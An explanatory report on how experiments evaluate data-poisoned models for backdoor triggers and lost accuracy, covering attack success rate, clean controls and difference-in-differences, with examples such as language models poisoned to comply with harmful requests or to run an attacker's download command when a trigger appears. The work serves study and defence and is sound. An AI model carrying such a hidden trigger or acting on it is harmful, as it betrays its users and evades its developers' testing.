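# How experiments test poisoned AI models for backdoor triggers and performance loss

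## Backdoors, poisoned models and the two questions an experiment asks

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden association between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and a behaviour chosen by an attacker. When the trigger is absent, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers can install backdoors in several ways, such as directly editing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). This report covers data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data and the model learns the backdoor from them during ordinary training. To find out what planted examples do, researchers deliberately poison some models and compare them with unpoisoned ones.

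Suppose a developer wants a model that classifies film reviews. The developer collects thousands of reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and a training program adjusts the model's weights until its guesses mostly agree with the labels. Training reinforces whatever regularities in the examples help predict the labels, so the model can learn that "dull" counts against a film without anyone writing that rule. If an attacker has added reviews that contain the rare word "isinglass" and are all labeled "positive", however harsh they are, the word predicts the label perfectly in those examples, and training reinforces that regularity too. The finished model still distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones, but it calls even a savage review positive if it contains "isinglass".

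This model is the poisoned model. The same developer trains the clean control model in the same way, but without the planted reviews. "Isinglass" is the trigger, and the label "positive" is the target behaviour. A review that contains the word is a triggered input, and a review without it is an untriggered input. Many papers call these "poisoned" and "clean" inputs, which makes them easy to confuse with the poisoned and clean models.

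In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) poisoned classifiers of film and product reviews. With one of their triggers, 99.9% of triggered film reviews received the target label, while performance on untriggered ones fell by 0.1%. Backdoors also work in models that write text. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The training data also included planted examples in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came first and the answer agreed with the user. When a user suggests Quito, the resulting model answers Lima unless the phrase appears, in which case it answers Quito.

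### What a backdoor is not

Many poisoning attacks use no trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that make a model worse on all inputs, for example by flipping labels in the training data. This damage usually shows up in standard performance figures, so the developer of the review classifier would probably notice it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks on language models, three of which used a trigger string. The fourth, belief manipulation, used no trigger but was less conspicuous than availability poisoning. It made a model favour one product over another, or assert a false fact, for any user who asked about the subject.

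The distinction isn't sharp, because a topic can also serve as a trigger. For experiments, though, it matters whether the trigger is separable, meaning that a tester can remove it and hold everything else in the input fixed. A tester can delete "isinglass" from a review and still have the same review, but can't remove the brands from a question about which of two printer brands is more reliable and still have the same question.

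Adversarial inputs differ from poisoning in that the attacker leaves training alone. In this kind of attack, which NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a change to the input, often a tiny one, that makes an untampered model give the wrong answer. The attacker is limited to weaknesses the search finds, whereas someone who poisons the data picks a trigger first and lets training create the weakness. An adversarial pattern is closer to a backdoor trigger when it fools a model on many different inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) likens such a universal pattern to a "ghost" backdoor and gives two ways to tell it from a planted one. The pattern depends on the model, so the attacker can't choose it freely, and it usually succeeds much less often. The second difference is only a tendency. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in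 Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports trigger-like patterns in models with no poison in their training data, including a downloaded text model.

Ordinary errors can also look like backdoors. If the clean control model trained on three reviews containing "isinglass", all favourable, it might lean towards "positive" on that word without any attacker being involved. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe meeting this problem on a large scale in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on finding backdoors, or "trojans". When a network consistently misclassifies one category, they write, it can be hard to determine whether the cause is a trojan or bad training. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. The organisers made their test models as accurate as possible so that there would be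 fewer ordinary errors to mistake for backdoors, but the competing teams still had to design filters against them.

Whether a behaviour counts as a backdoor, in the sense used here, depends partly on whether somebody put it there. Testing a model's outputs can reveal the behaviour but not its origin, because the same behaviour can have several causes. Experimenters therefore train a clean control model in the same way but without the planted examples, so they can tell what difference those examples made.

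### BadNets and the two measures

The usual way of reporting these experiments goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though Gao and colleagues trace earlier neural-network backdoors to 2013 and point to parallel work by other groups in 2017. *BadNets* considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, tests it on held-back images, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed figure. A dishonest firm's network must therefore both pass the customer's test and misbehave when the trigger appears.

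They measured both, first on the task of reading handwritten digits, where the clean network was right 99.5% of the time. For each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, they trained a network to make that substitution whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. On untriggered images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and in some cases slightly below it. They scored triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate on these images means a successful attack. That rate never exceeded 0.09%.

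Later work mostly reports the success directly, as the attack success rate (ASR), and sets clean accuracy beside it. As simple counts, the form that they take in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the two are:

**ASR = triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs**

**Clean accuracy = untriggered inputs that the model gets right ÷ all untriggered inputs**

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses F′ for the poisoned model, x for an ordinary input with correct answer y, τ(x) for the same input with the trigger inserted, and y_atk(x) for the output the attacker wants. ASR is the share of test inputs for which F′(τ(x)) = y_atk(x), and clean accuracy is the share for which F′(x) = y. Both measures test the same model, but ASR compares its outputs on triggered inputs with the attacker's intended outputs, while clean accuracy compares its outputs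 on ordinary inputs with the correct answers. If the review classifier labels 960 of 1,000 triggered negative reviews positive, its ASR is 96%. If it labels 910 of 1,000 untriggered reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 91%.

Chen and colleagues define the second measure differently, as the share of untriggered inputs on which the poisoned model gives the same label as a model trained only on clean data. This is stricter than comparing accuracies, because two classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly can still disagree on as many as 200 if their errors fall on different reviews.

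### Why neither number is an answer by itself

Researchers run these experiments to find out whether the trigger causes the target behaviour and whether the model has lost ordinary performance. Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy help answer these questions, but each measures only one model on one set of inputs, and answering either question requires a comparison.

A case from *Under the Skin* (2026) shows how misleading an attack success rate can be on its own. One of the paper's tasks is classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with "negative" as the attacker's target. On reviews without a trigger, the "attack success rate" stays close to 50% because half the reviews are negative, and the models' correct answers on those reviews count as attack successes.

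The same arithmetic applies to the isinglass example. Given 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, a clean control model with 95% accuracy will label about 475 of the positive reviews and 25 of the negative ones as positive. If the word "isinglass" has no effect on the model, adding it to every review will leave those numbers unchanged, so the ASR will be 50% without any backdoor. Testing only on negative reviews lowers the ASR to 5%, which is the model's ordinary error rate.

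Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a clean control model. The poisoned models in Khilar's experiments answered about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, and the figure was about the same without the backdoor, so the poison had barely reduced accuracy. A poisoned model that scored 97% could still have lost accuracy if the clean control model reached 99%.

Most developers run neither comparison. They test the model on held-out inputs that nobody has tampered with, which has almost no chance of exposing the trigger. If "isinglass" turns up in one review in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 reviews has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a single wrong label among a thousand would look like any other mistake. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation on clean images was not enough to detect their attack. Zhang and colleagues found the same in language models that they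 had poisoned to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, text from the poisoned and clean models was indistinguishable in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is, computed with another language model.

One might expect an ordinary test to settle at least the second question, since ordinary performance is what it measures. It does so only in part, because an average can hold steady while one kind of input suffers. Gu and colleagues also poisoned a detector of US traffic signs so that a sticker on a stop sign made the network report a speed-limit sign. They tried three stickers, each with its own poisoned network:

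| Network | Accuracy, all untriggered signs | Accuracy, untriggered speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The flower network has higher average accuracy than the clean one and would pass any test based on that average, yet it is 3.6 points worse at recognising speed-limit signs. With the bomb sticker, average accuracy drops by 2.9 points and accuracy on speed-limit signs by 12. In all three networks, the loss is largest in the class the attacker wanted stop signs to be mistaken for. Each sticker has only one network, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance in training, though the 12-point drop is harder to explain that way.

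### Planted triggers and open audits

In every experiment so far, the researchers planted the trigger themselves. Because they know the trigger, can insert it or leave it out, and can train a clean control model, they can measure how strongly it works in a given model. This setup cannot show whether a model from somewhere else contains a backdoor.

That is the problem of an auditor, who lacks most of what the experimenter has. Khilar describes someone who receives a model that another party has trained further, and who suspects it has a hidden trigger phrase but doesn't know whether it does. This auditor cannot compute an ASR without triggered inputs, and guessing the phrase is impractical. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (tokens are the word-pieces that a language model reads), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of that length. Auditors therefore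 need detectors, which are methods that try to find a backdoor without being given the trigger. To test detectors, organisers supply models without revealing which ones they know to have backdoors. For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues report 19,264 models, roughly half of them with planted trojans.

An open audit can still find that a phrase changes what a model does, but it is difficult to say why. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for example, the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download. It gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of its standing instructions, running each combination five times. The versions differed only in details irrelevant to the code, such as who the customer was. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the instructions had no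 such details and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

At the usual 5% threshold, about six in 120 harmless phrasings would look significant by chance. But the ones that CrowdStrike singles out concern Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, subjects on which it had reason to expect an effect. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the effect is probably real. CrowdStrike could not establish whether it is a backdoor, because it had no copy of R1 trained without any suspect data. It compared R1 with other developers' models, which differ from R1 in far more than their training data. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training for political conformity left the model with negative associations to certain names, and that these affected the code it wrote.

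## Comparing two models on two kinds of input

Testing both the poisoned model and the clean control model on triggered and untriggered inputs gives four combinations, or cells. In each cell an experimenter can count how often the model shows the target behaviour and how often it does its ordinary task correctly.

Suppose the developer of the review classifier tests both models on 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews, once as written and once with "isinglass" added. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

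| Model | Input | Negative reviews labelled "positive" | Accuracy on all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Triggered | 94% | 52% |
| Poisoned | Untriggered | 9% | 92% |
| Clean control | Triggered | 14% | 91% |
| Clean control | Untriggered | 6% | 94% |

### What each cell rules out

The 94% in the top row is the ASR, and several things other than a backdoor could produce it.

The poisoned model's 9% on untriggered reviews shows that it doesn't call most negative reviews positive regardless of the trigger. Real models don't always pass this check. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) trained speech-recognition models to output a fixed phrase whenever one particular person spoke. Two of the models also output it for other people, which tests using only the target speaker's recordings would not have shown. On one benchmark of ordinary speech, the smaller of the two did so for 26.12% of utterances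 and the larger for 19.46%, while two models from other families never did.

A general tendency of the word "isinglass" to push review classifiers towards "positive" can't explain most of the poisoned model's 94%, because the clean control model reached only 14% on the same triggered reviews. Since the reviews were identical, the gap must come from the models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the internal activity of language models. It compares a clean and a backdoored model on identical triggered prompts and attributes systematic differences in their activity to the weights.

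How often a clean model shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs depends heavily on the task. Dey and Islam (2026) measured this rate, which they call the clean-label floor, for image classifiers in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. A model trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats even without a trigger. If a defence reduced the ASR to 6%, the backdoor would have almost no effect in the dog and cat experiment, but in the truck and deer experiment the model would still make the attacker's mistake about 60 times as often as a clean one.

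The clean control model's error rate on untriggered inputs is the baseline for interpreting the other cells. In the invented table it is 6%, so adding "isinglass" accounts for only 8 of the 14 points in the cell above. Without that baseline, a developer might attribute all 14 points to the word. The poisoned model's error rate on untriggered reviews is 9%, but a clean model would make most of those errors too, so at most about 3 points come from the poison.

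*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested poisoned models that generate text by filling in masked words. One of them, poisoned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared, complied with 89% of triggered prompts and 18% of the same prompts without the trigger. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply. Running the same prompts through a clean control model would test that explanation. A rate near 18% would support it, whereas a rate near zero would mean that the poison had weakened the model's refusals in general.

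Running the clean control model on triggered inputs is probably the easiest of the four tests to forget, because the other three results can look perfect without it. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) study counselling chatbots whose trigger is wording that a user might plausibly choose. They state the attacker's aim as two mathematical conditions. The poisoned model must be much more likely to give the target reply with the trigger than without it, and without the trigger it must behave almost exactly like the clean model. A model with no backdoor would satisfy both conditions if the trigger wording itself invited the target reply. This could realistically happen in counselling, where a client's choice of words ought to change the advice.

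### Subtracting one change from another

The difference-in-differences combines the four cells into one number. Write P for the poisoned model's rate of target behaviour and C for the clean control model's:

**Difference-in-differences = (P_triggered − P_untriggered) − (C_triggered − C_untriggered)**

For the review classifier this is (94 − 9) − (14 − 6) = 85 − 8 = 77 percentage points. Adding "isinglass" raises the poisoned model's rate by 85 points and the clean model's by 8, so the planted examples account for the other 77. Economists estimate a policy's effect the same way, by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in a region that didn't.

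The contrast for accuracy has the same form, with A for accuracy:

**Accuracy contrast = (A_P,triggered − A_P,untriggered) − (A_C,triggered − A_C,untriggered)**

Here it comes to (52 − 92) − (91 − 94) = −40 + 3 = −37 points. The trigger lowers the poisoned model's accuracy by 40 points, but 3 of those points would be lost in a clean model too. The result is about half the 77 points above because half of the reviews are positive, and on those the trigger pushes the model towards the right answer.

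The poisoned model is also 2 points less accurate than the clean one on ordinary reviews (92% against 94%). The contrast does not include this loss because it measures each model's change from its own untriggered accuracy. But this is the loss most users would experience, since they will never type "isinglass". Experimenters therefore have to report the untriggered comparison separately.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the planted examples only if the two models differ in nothing but the poison, the experimenter inserts the trigger in the same way for both, and the control model has no backdoor of its own. These conditions are adapted from *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), which sets them out for a related design in which the experimenter applies a backdoor defence to both models and compares accuracy before and after. Whether the first condition holds depends on how the experimenter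 builds the clean model.

Subtracting the clean model's 8 points also requires assuming that, without the backdoor, the word would have moved the poisoned model by about 8 points too. This is reasonable when the two models start at 6% and 9%, but much less so when they start far apart.

### When the trigger does damage by itself

A trigger can cause errors even in a model that has no backdoor. For instance, a sticker can cover part of a road sign, and an unusual phrase can lead a language model away from the question. In 2017, Gu and colleagues took measurements that could separate these errors from those caused by a backdoor. Besides the attack that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs, they trained a network to misread any sign with a yellow square sticker on it. They tested this network and a clean one on signs with and without the sticker, then retrained both networks to recognise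 Swedish signs and repeated the test.

| Test | Clean network: untriggered, triggered | Poisoned network: untriggered, triggered | Accuracy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs | 90.0%, 82.0% | 86.4%, 1.3% | −77.1 points |
| Swedish signs, after retraining | 72.7%, 70.2% | 74.9%, 61.6% | −10.8 points |
| Swedish warning signs only | 68.1%, 50.8% | 63.5%, 40.9% | −5.3 points |

On US signs, the sticker makes the clean network lose 8 points and the poisoned network lose 85. After retraining, the poisoned network loses 13.3 points on average. Gu and colleagues attribute that drop to their attack, noting that the clean network shows no similar one. The averages support this explanation, but on warning signs the clean network loses 17.3 points and the poisoned network 22.6, so the sticker alone would explain about three quarters of the drop there.

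The same check matters for agents that learn to act, such as simulated robots. *BAFFLE* (2022) tests whether the trigger makes poisoned agents do worse by activating the backdoor or by disturbing what any agent would observe. Showing the trigger reduced performance by an average of 3.3% in clean agents and 27.4% in poisoned agents, so the backdoor explains about 24 of the 27 points. The trigger's effect on clean agents was larger in robot control (4.0%) than in a driving task (1.3%), where the trigger took up a smaller part of the observation.

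To compute an accuracy contrast, experimenters must score triggered inputs against their true labels rather than the attacker's. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports the resulting score as triggered accuracy. It often fell to around 25–36% for poisoned models that sort news stories into the four topics of the AG News dataset. If the topics are equally common, a completely successful attack would produce a score of about 25%, because a model that assigns every story to the attacker's topic is still right about a quarter of them. The triggered accuracy that indicates complete failure therefore depends on the task, and 25% on four topics can be as complete a failure as 1.3% on road signs.

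### High success rates in models without a backdoor

The best-known demonstration that the clean model matters is *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had been developing "stealthy" text triggers that are a way of writing rather than an odd word. In a style attack, a program rewrites the input in a style such as poetry, and in a syntactic attack it rewrites the input to fit a particular sentence structure. Papers on these attacks reported very high success rates. Shen and colleagues trained a clean model alongside each poisoned one and gave both the same triggered test set.

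These are their results for BERT, a widely used language model, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The last column is the poisoned model's rate minus the clean model's, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD).

| Trigger | ASR, poisoned model | ASR, clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry-style rewriting | 93.35% | 79.45% | 13.90 points |
| Syntactic rewriting | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.72 points |
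| Inserted word | 100% | 8.92% | 91.08 points |

All three attacks have about the same attack success rate, but that rate alone doesn't show how much the poisoning contributed. A model trained without poisoned examples gave the attacker's label to nearly four in five of the poetic reviews. The planted examples had some effect on the poisoned model, but it would have reached most of its success rate without them.

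Shen and colleagues found two ways that rewriting a text can make a test count a successful attack even without a backdoor. Rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that a clean model misclassifies it. To find such inputs, they measured how improbable each rewritten review was, and they classed 21.1% of the poetry-style test set as foreign to the training data. Rewriting can also change a review's meaning. If the program turns an unfavourable sentence into a favourable one, "positive" becomes the correct answer, but the experimenter still uses the original label and counts a successful attack. In one of their examples, the rewritten sentence praises "the great work of polanski", so the attacker's label is also the correct one.

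These causes are real, but the published figures don't show that they add up to 79.45%. Even if the clean model misread every foreign input, that would account for about 21 percentage points. Ordinary errors might add another 9, judging by the clean model's rate with an inserted word, which leaves a review's meaning largely intact. Changed labels and any other causes would have to account for the remaining nearly 50 points. Shen and colleagues identified suspected label changes with an automatic method and checked them by hand, but they give examples without reporting what share of labels changed. Rewriting may well change that many labels, but checking this would require people to relabel the whole test set.

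A clean model's rate on one dataset is also a poor guide to its rate on another. With syntactic rewriting as the trigger, a clean BERT model's rate was 25.46% on film reviews but only 3.76% on a dataset of offensive posts, where the poisoned model's rate was 99.19%. Poisoning therefore seems to account for almost all of the trigger's success on the offensive posts, but only part of it on the film reviews.

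### Where the ASR difference goes wrong

Shen and colleagues define their metric as

**ASRD = |P_triggered − C_triggered|**

This is much better than the raw ASR, and for the film reviews it is probably close to the full contrast. But it ignores how the models behave without the trigger, discards the sign of the difference, and is hard to interpret when a rate is close to 0 or 100%.

Without the absolute value, the ASR difference equals the difference-in-differences plus the gap between the two models on untriggered inputs (P_untriggered − C_untriggered). In the invented table that is 77 + 3 = 80. When neither model shows much target behaviour without the trigger, the extra term is close to zero and both metrics give the same answer. It can also be very large. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, published rates for chat models poisoned to answer harmful requests when a trigger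 word appears, along with rates for the original models. From these one can compute both metrics:

| Chat model | Original model: untriggered, triggered | Poisoned model: untriggered, triggered | ASR difference | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.05%, 26.32% | 35.40%, 87.88% | 61.56 points | 47.21 points |
| Mistral-7B | 84.47%, 83.21% | 57.92%, 89.80% | 6.59 points | 33.14 points |

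Even without the trigger, the poisoned LLaMA model answers harmful requests about 14 points more often than the original, and the ASR difference includes those points in the backdoor's effect. The distortion is larger for Mistral, where the trigger raises the poisoned model's rate by 32 points but the ASR difference is only 6.59. The difference is small because the original model already answers most harmful requests, while the poisoned model answers far fewer without the trigger. Only a comparison that includes the results without the trigger shows that the backdoor works.

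The "original" models appear to be the ones Li and colleagues started from, before any further training, and not controls that went through the same training without the planted examples. Mistral's lower rate without the trigger may therefore come from the extra training in general and have little to do with the poison. The difference-in-differences removes a fixed gap of this kind, which is a reason to prefer it here, but it can't remove any effect the extra training had on how the model reacts to the trigger word.

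Which number to use also depends on the question. For Mistral, 33.14 points is the better measure of what the trigger does, while 6.59 points better measures how much more harm the poisoned model would do than the original when the trigger is present.

Xu and colleagues face the same choice in tests of defences. Before any defence, their poisoned image classifiers were 2.06 points less accurate than the clean ones. They then applied fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network and retrains the rest. The poisoned models lost 1.27 points less accuracy than the clean ones, so the difference-in-differences suggests that poisoning made the defence less harmful to accuracy. But the poisoned models ended up 0.80 points behind, so a comparison of final accuracies suggests the opposite. Both figures are correct, and they differ by the starting gap. Xu and colleagues argue that the data can't show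 which part of the loss is due to removing the backdoor, so they report both figures and correct neither. Studies of defences often have no clean model, which both comparisons require. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, recommends that they report how a model behaves when the defence is in place and there has been no attack.

Because the ASR difference is an absolute value, it doesn't show which model gave the attacker's label more often. If a clean model gave that label to 60% of triggered inputs and the poisoned model to only 40%, the attack would have backfired, but the ASR difference would be 20 points, the same as if the attack had raised the rate by 20 points. Taking the absolute value also makes noise look like an effect. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 50% and an experimenter tests them on 400 triggered inputs. If their errors are independent,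 the ASR difference will average nearly 3 points even though the attack has no effect. A signed difference would average zero over repeated experiments.

When the clean model's rate is already near 100%, the poisoned model's rate can't be much higher. On a hate-speech dataset, with the poetry trigger, Shen and colleagues measured 88.55% for the clean model and 90.04% for the poisoned one. They concluded from differences of this size, about 1 point, that the style attack does not count as a backdoor attack on that dataset, and they left the dataset out of their tests of defences. But the largest possible difference there was 11.45 points. Dividing the measured difference by the largest possible one gives the poetry trigger 13% on hate speech and 68% on film reviews, where the plain difference of 13.90 points makes the attack look weak. The 13% seems to support their conclusion about hate speech.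 With biblical style and another language model, however, the difference on the same dataset was 4.57 points out of a possible 10.55, or 43%, so dismissing the attack on the whole dataset looks hasty.

When both rates are near zero, the difference between them can make a large relative increase look small. If a clean agent deletes a user's files in 0.01% of sessions and a poisoned one does so in 0.5% of triggered sessions, the difference is about half a percentage point, but the risk is fifty times higher.

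The difference-in-differences has the same weakness and can fail more badly. For example, the trigger alone might raise the clean model's rate from 60% to 80%, while the poisoned model shows the target behaviour on 90% of untriggered inputs and 100% of triggered ones. The contrast is then 10 − 20 = −10 points, which suggests that the poison weakened the trigger, even though the poisoned model's rate could rise by at most 10 points. No single number summarizes such a case well, so it is sensible to publish all four rates.

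The full contrast is most useful when the target behaviour is already common, when the poisoned and clean models differ on untriggered inputs, or when the trigger changes the input enough to affect behaviour by itself. Otherwise, the ASR difference is usually enough. But an experimenter has to test both models on untriggered inputs to find out which situation applies, and those results supply the remaining data for the full contrast.

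### The four cells in a study of poisoned agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested all four combinations on agents, which are language models that carry out requests by writing computer commands. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters (4B) from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then trained every model on the same clean data to turn it into an agent. The attack was meant to make a model write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. In the main result, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", as might occur on Anthropic's machines. The test requests used paths that did not appear in the poison.

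| Model | Triggered prompts | Untriggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 92.7% of prompts for the 4B model, counting at least one hit in 32 attempts | 0.0% to 0.06% of samples |
| Clean control | 0% | 0% |

The top row mixes two units. Counting single samples throughout, the 4B model's rate is 50.9% on triggered prompts and at most 0.06% without a trigger. With either unit, the difference-in-differences is almost the same as the raw success rate, because the other three cells are at or near zero. They are that low largely because of the choice of target behaviour. A clean classifier choosing between "positive" and "negative" will often pick the attacker's label by accident, whereas a clean agent is very unlikely to produce the attacker's web address. The clean agent's zero is still of some use for checking the scoring, since a program that searched too loosely for suspicious commands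 would have flagged the clean models as well.

The control for untriggered inputs is less complete than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues gave the poisoned models two sets of untriggered prompts. The first was a standard test of 300 requests for commands, and the fully trained agents never produced the attacker's command on it. The 0.06% comes from the second set, which was made from prompts for a different trigger, a rare string of characters. These prompts closely match the ones with that trigger, because they keep the same task and surrounding text and only replace the string with a neutral identifier. The 4B model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of the prompts with the rare string, and no model did so for more than 1.0% of the prompts without it.

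The file-path trigger has no such matched set. Its prompts ask the model to set up machines, and some mention a remote setup script. Hu and colleagues deliberately rejected requests to download, install or set up software when they wrote the rare-string prompts, because these might act as triggers on their own. The untriggered prompts therefore leave out the kind of request used in the triggered prompts. A poisoned model that had learned to run the attacker's command for setup requests in general, whatever the path, would produce much the same results. The clean models' score of zero doesn't rule this out, since they never learned the command. That behavior seems unlikely to explain the whole 92.7%, given that the poison tied the command to the company's paths. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the word "anthropic", which could be tested by running the same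 requests with another name in the path.

To test ordinary performance, Hu and colleagues compared the models on five standard benchmarks after the initial training. At 4B, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. The poisoned figure pools both triggers, two designs of poison and three training runs of each, while the clean figure comes from a single run. After the further training, they scored the agents on the 300 command requests. The poisoned agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time and the clean agent 64.6%. They got the entire command right 11.5% and 11.9% of the time, respectively. With only 300 requests, these gaps could easily be due to chance.

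All of these scores come from untriggered inputs. They support the claim that a user who never encounters the trigger would notice no loss, but they don't show how the poisoned and clean models compare in accuracy on triggered inputs. The 4B agent did not produce the attacker's command in roughly half of the triggered samples, and Hu and colleagues did not measure whether it handled the user's request in those cases as well as a clean agent would have.

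## Choosing the clean model and the control inputs

An experimenter filling in the four cells has to decide which model counts as clean and which inputs count as untriggered. Each decision has several reasonable options, and different options can lead to opposite conclusions about the same poisoned model.

### Four candidates for the clean model

Many experiments start from a finished language model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset that includes the planted examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. In 100 of them, a trigger phrase followed a harmful request and the answer complied. They gave the resulting model 100 questions from each of three standard tests, and gave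 the same tests to the base model and to a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison:

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned without poison | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scores 20 points lower than the base model and 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. The 20-point loss includes the effect of the other 900 fine-tuning examples. None of the fine-tuning data was in multiple-choice format, and Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models' trouble answering with a letter.

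The 25-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the poison either. The researchers suspect the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. Their usual method pairs each planted example with an example of refusing a harmful request, so a dataset without the poison would have lacked the refusals too. The two models' training data would then differ by 200 examples, only half of them poison.

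The table below lists what each of the usual candidates leaves uncontrolled. The random seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

| Clean model | Amount of training | Exposure to the topic | Random seed | Later training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before fine-tuning | Lacks all the fine-tuning | Lacks everything in the fine-tuning data | No run to match | Lacks them |
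| Fine-tuned, poison left out | Slightly less, unless topped up | Lacks whatever only the poison contained | Can match, but the order of examples shifts | Can match |
| Fine-tuned, harmless examples in the poison's place | Same | Nearly the same | Can match, order included | Can match |
| Unrelated public model | Different, often unknown | Different, often unknown | Different | Different |

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, as it may have done to the Mistral chat model above. Khilar scored how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's weights with respect to each token in its vocabulary. In two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Comparing a poisoned model only with its base requires no extra training, but a tester would find many of the same changes and might mistake them for traces of a backdoor. Khilar therefore uses several clean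 fine-tuned models as the reference. They don't fully match the poisoned models, since they were trained on 8 examples per fact instead of 12.

An unrelated public model is even further from a matched control, as in CrowdStrike's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with other developers' models, but it can still serve as a rough baseline for a target behaviour that is rare in all ordinary models. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 instructions. The poisoned model wrote negatively about Joe Biden in 44.5% of answers about him, compared with 0% for clean Alpaca and 0.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's training answers. Either comparison is enough to show that 44.5% is abnormal. The OpenAI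 model would be useless as a baseline for ordinary performance, however, because it solved 62.8% of a set of Python problems while clean Alpaca solved 9.8%.

A public model can come close to a matched control if its developers publish enough for others to repeat its training. The developers of the Pythia language models released their code and many intermediate versions. Souly and colleagues took a version from step 142,000 of 143,000 and trained it on five batches of poison and then 995 clean batches, which gave it the same total number of steps as the released model. The two models' scores differed by at most 1 point on each of eight standard tests. Souly and colleagues tested the released model themselves, and on one test their score for it was 1.5 points above the published one. If they had used the published score as the baseline, a difference in test procedure would have looked like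 an effect of the poison.

### Leaving the poison out or putting something in its place

Developers who fine-tune their own control still have to decide what to do with the gap that the poison leaves. Yan and colleagues tried both options. In their poisoned dataset, 520 planted examples took the place of 520 ordinary ones. One control trained on the original Alpaca data. Another trained on data that included the same instructions as the poison, but with ordinary answers. They ran separate attacks to make the model negative about Biden, to make it positive about him, and to make it insert a useless line into Python code:

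| Training data | Negative answers about Biden | Positive answers about Biden | Python problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.0% | 82.5% | 9.8% |
| Same instructions as the poison, ordinary answers | 0.5% | 78.0% | 11.6% |
| Poisoned, for the attack in question | 44.5% | 93.0% | 12.8% |

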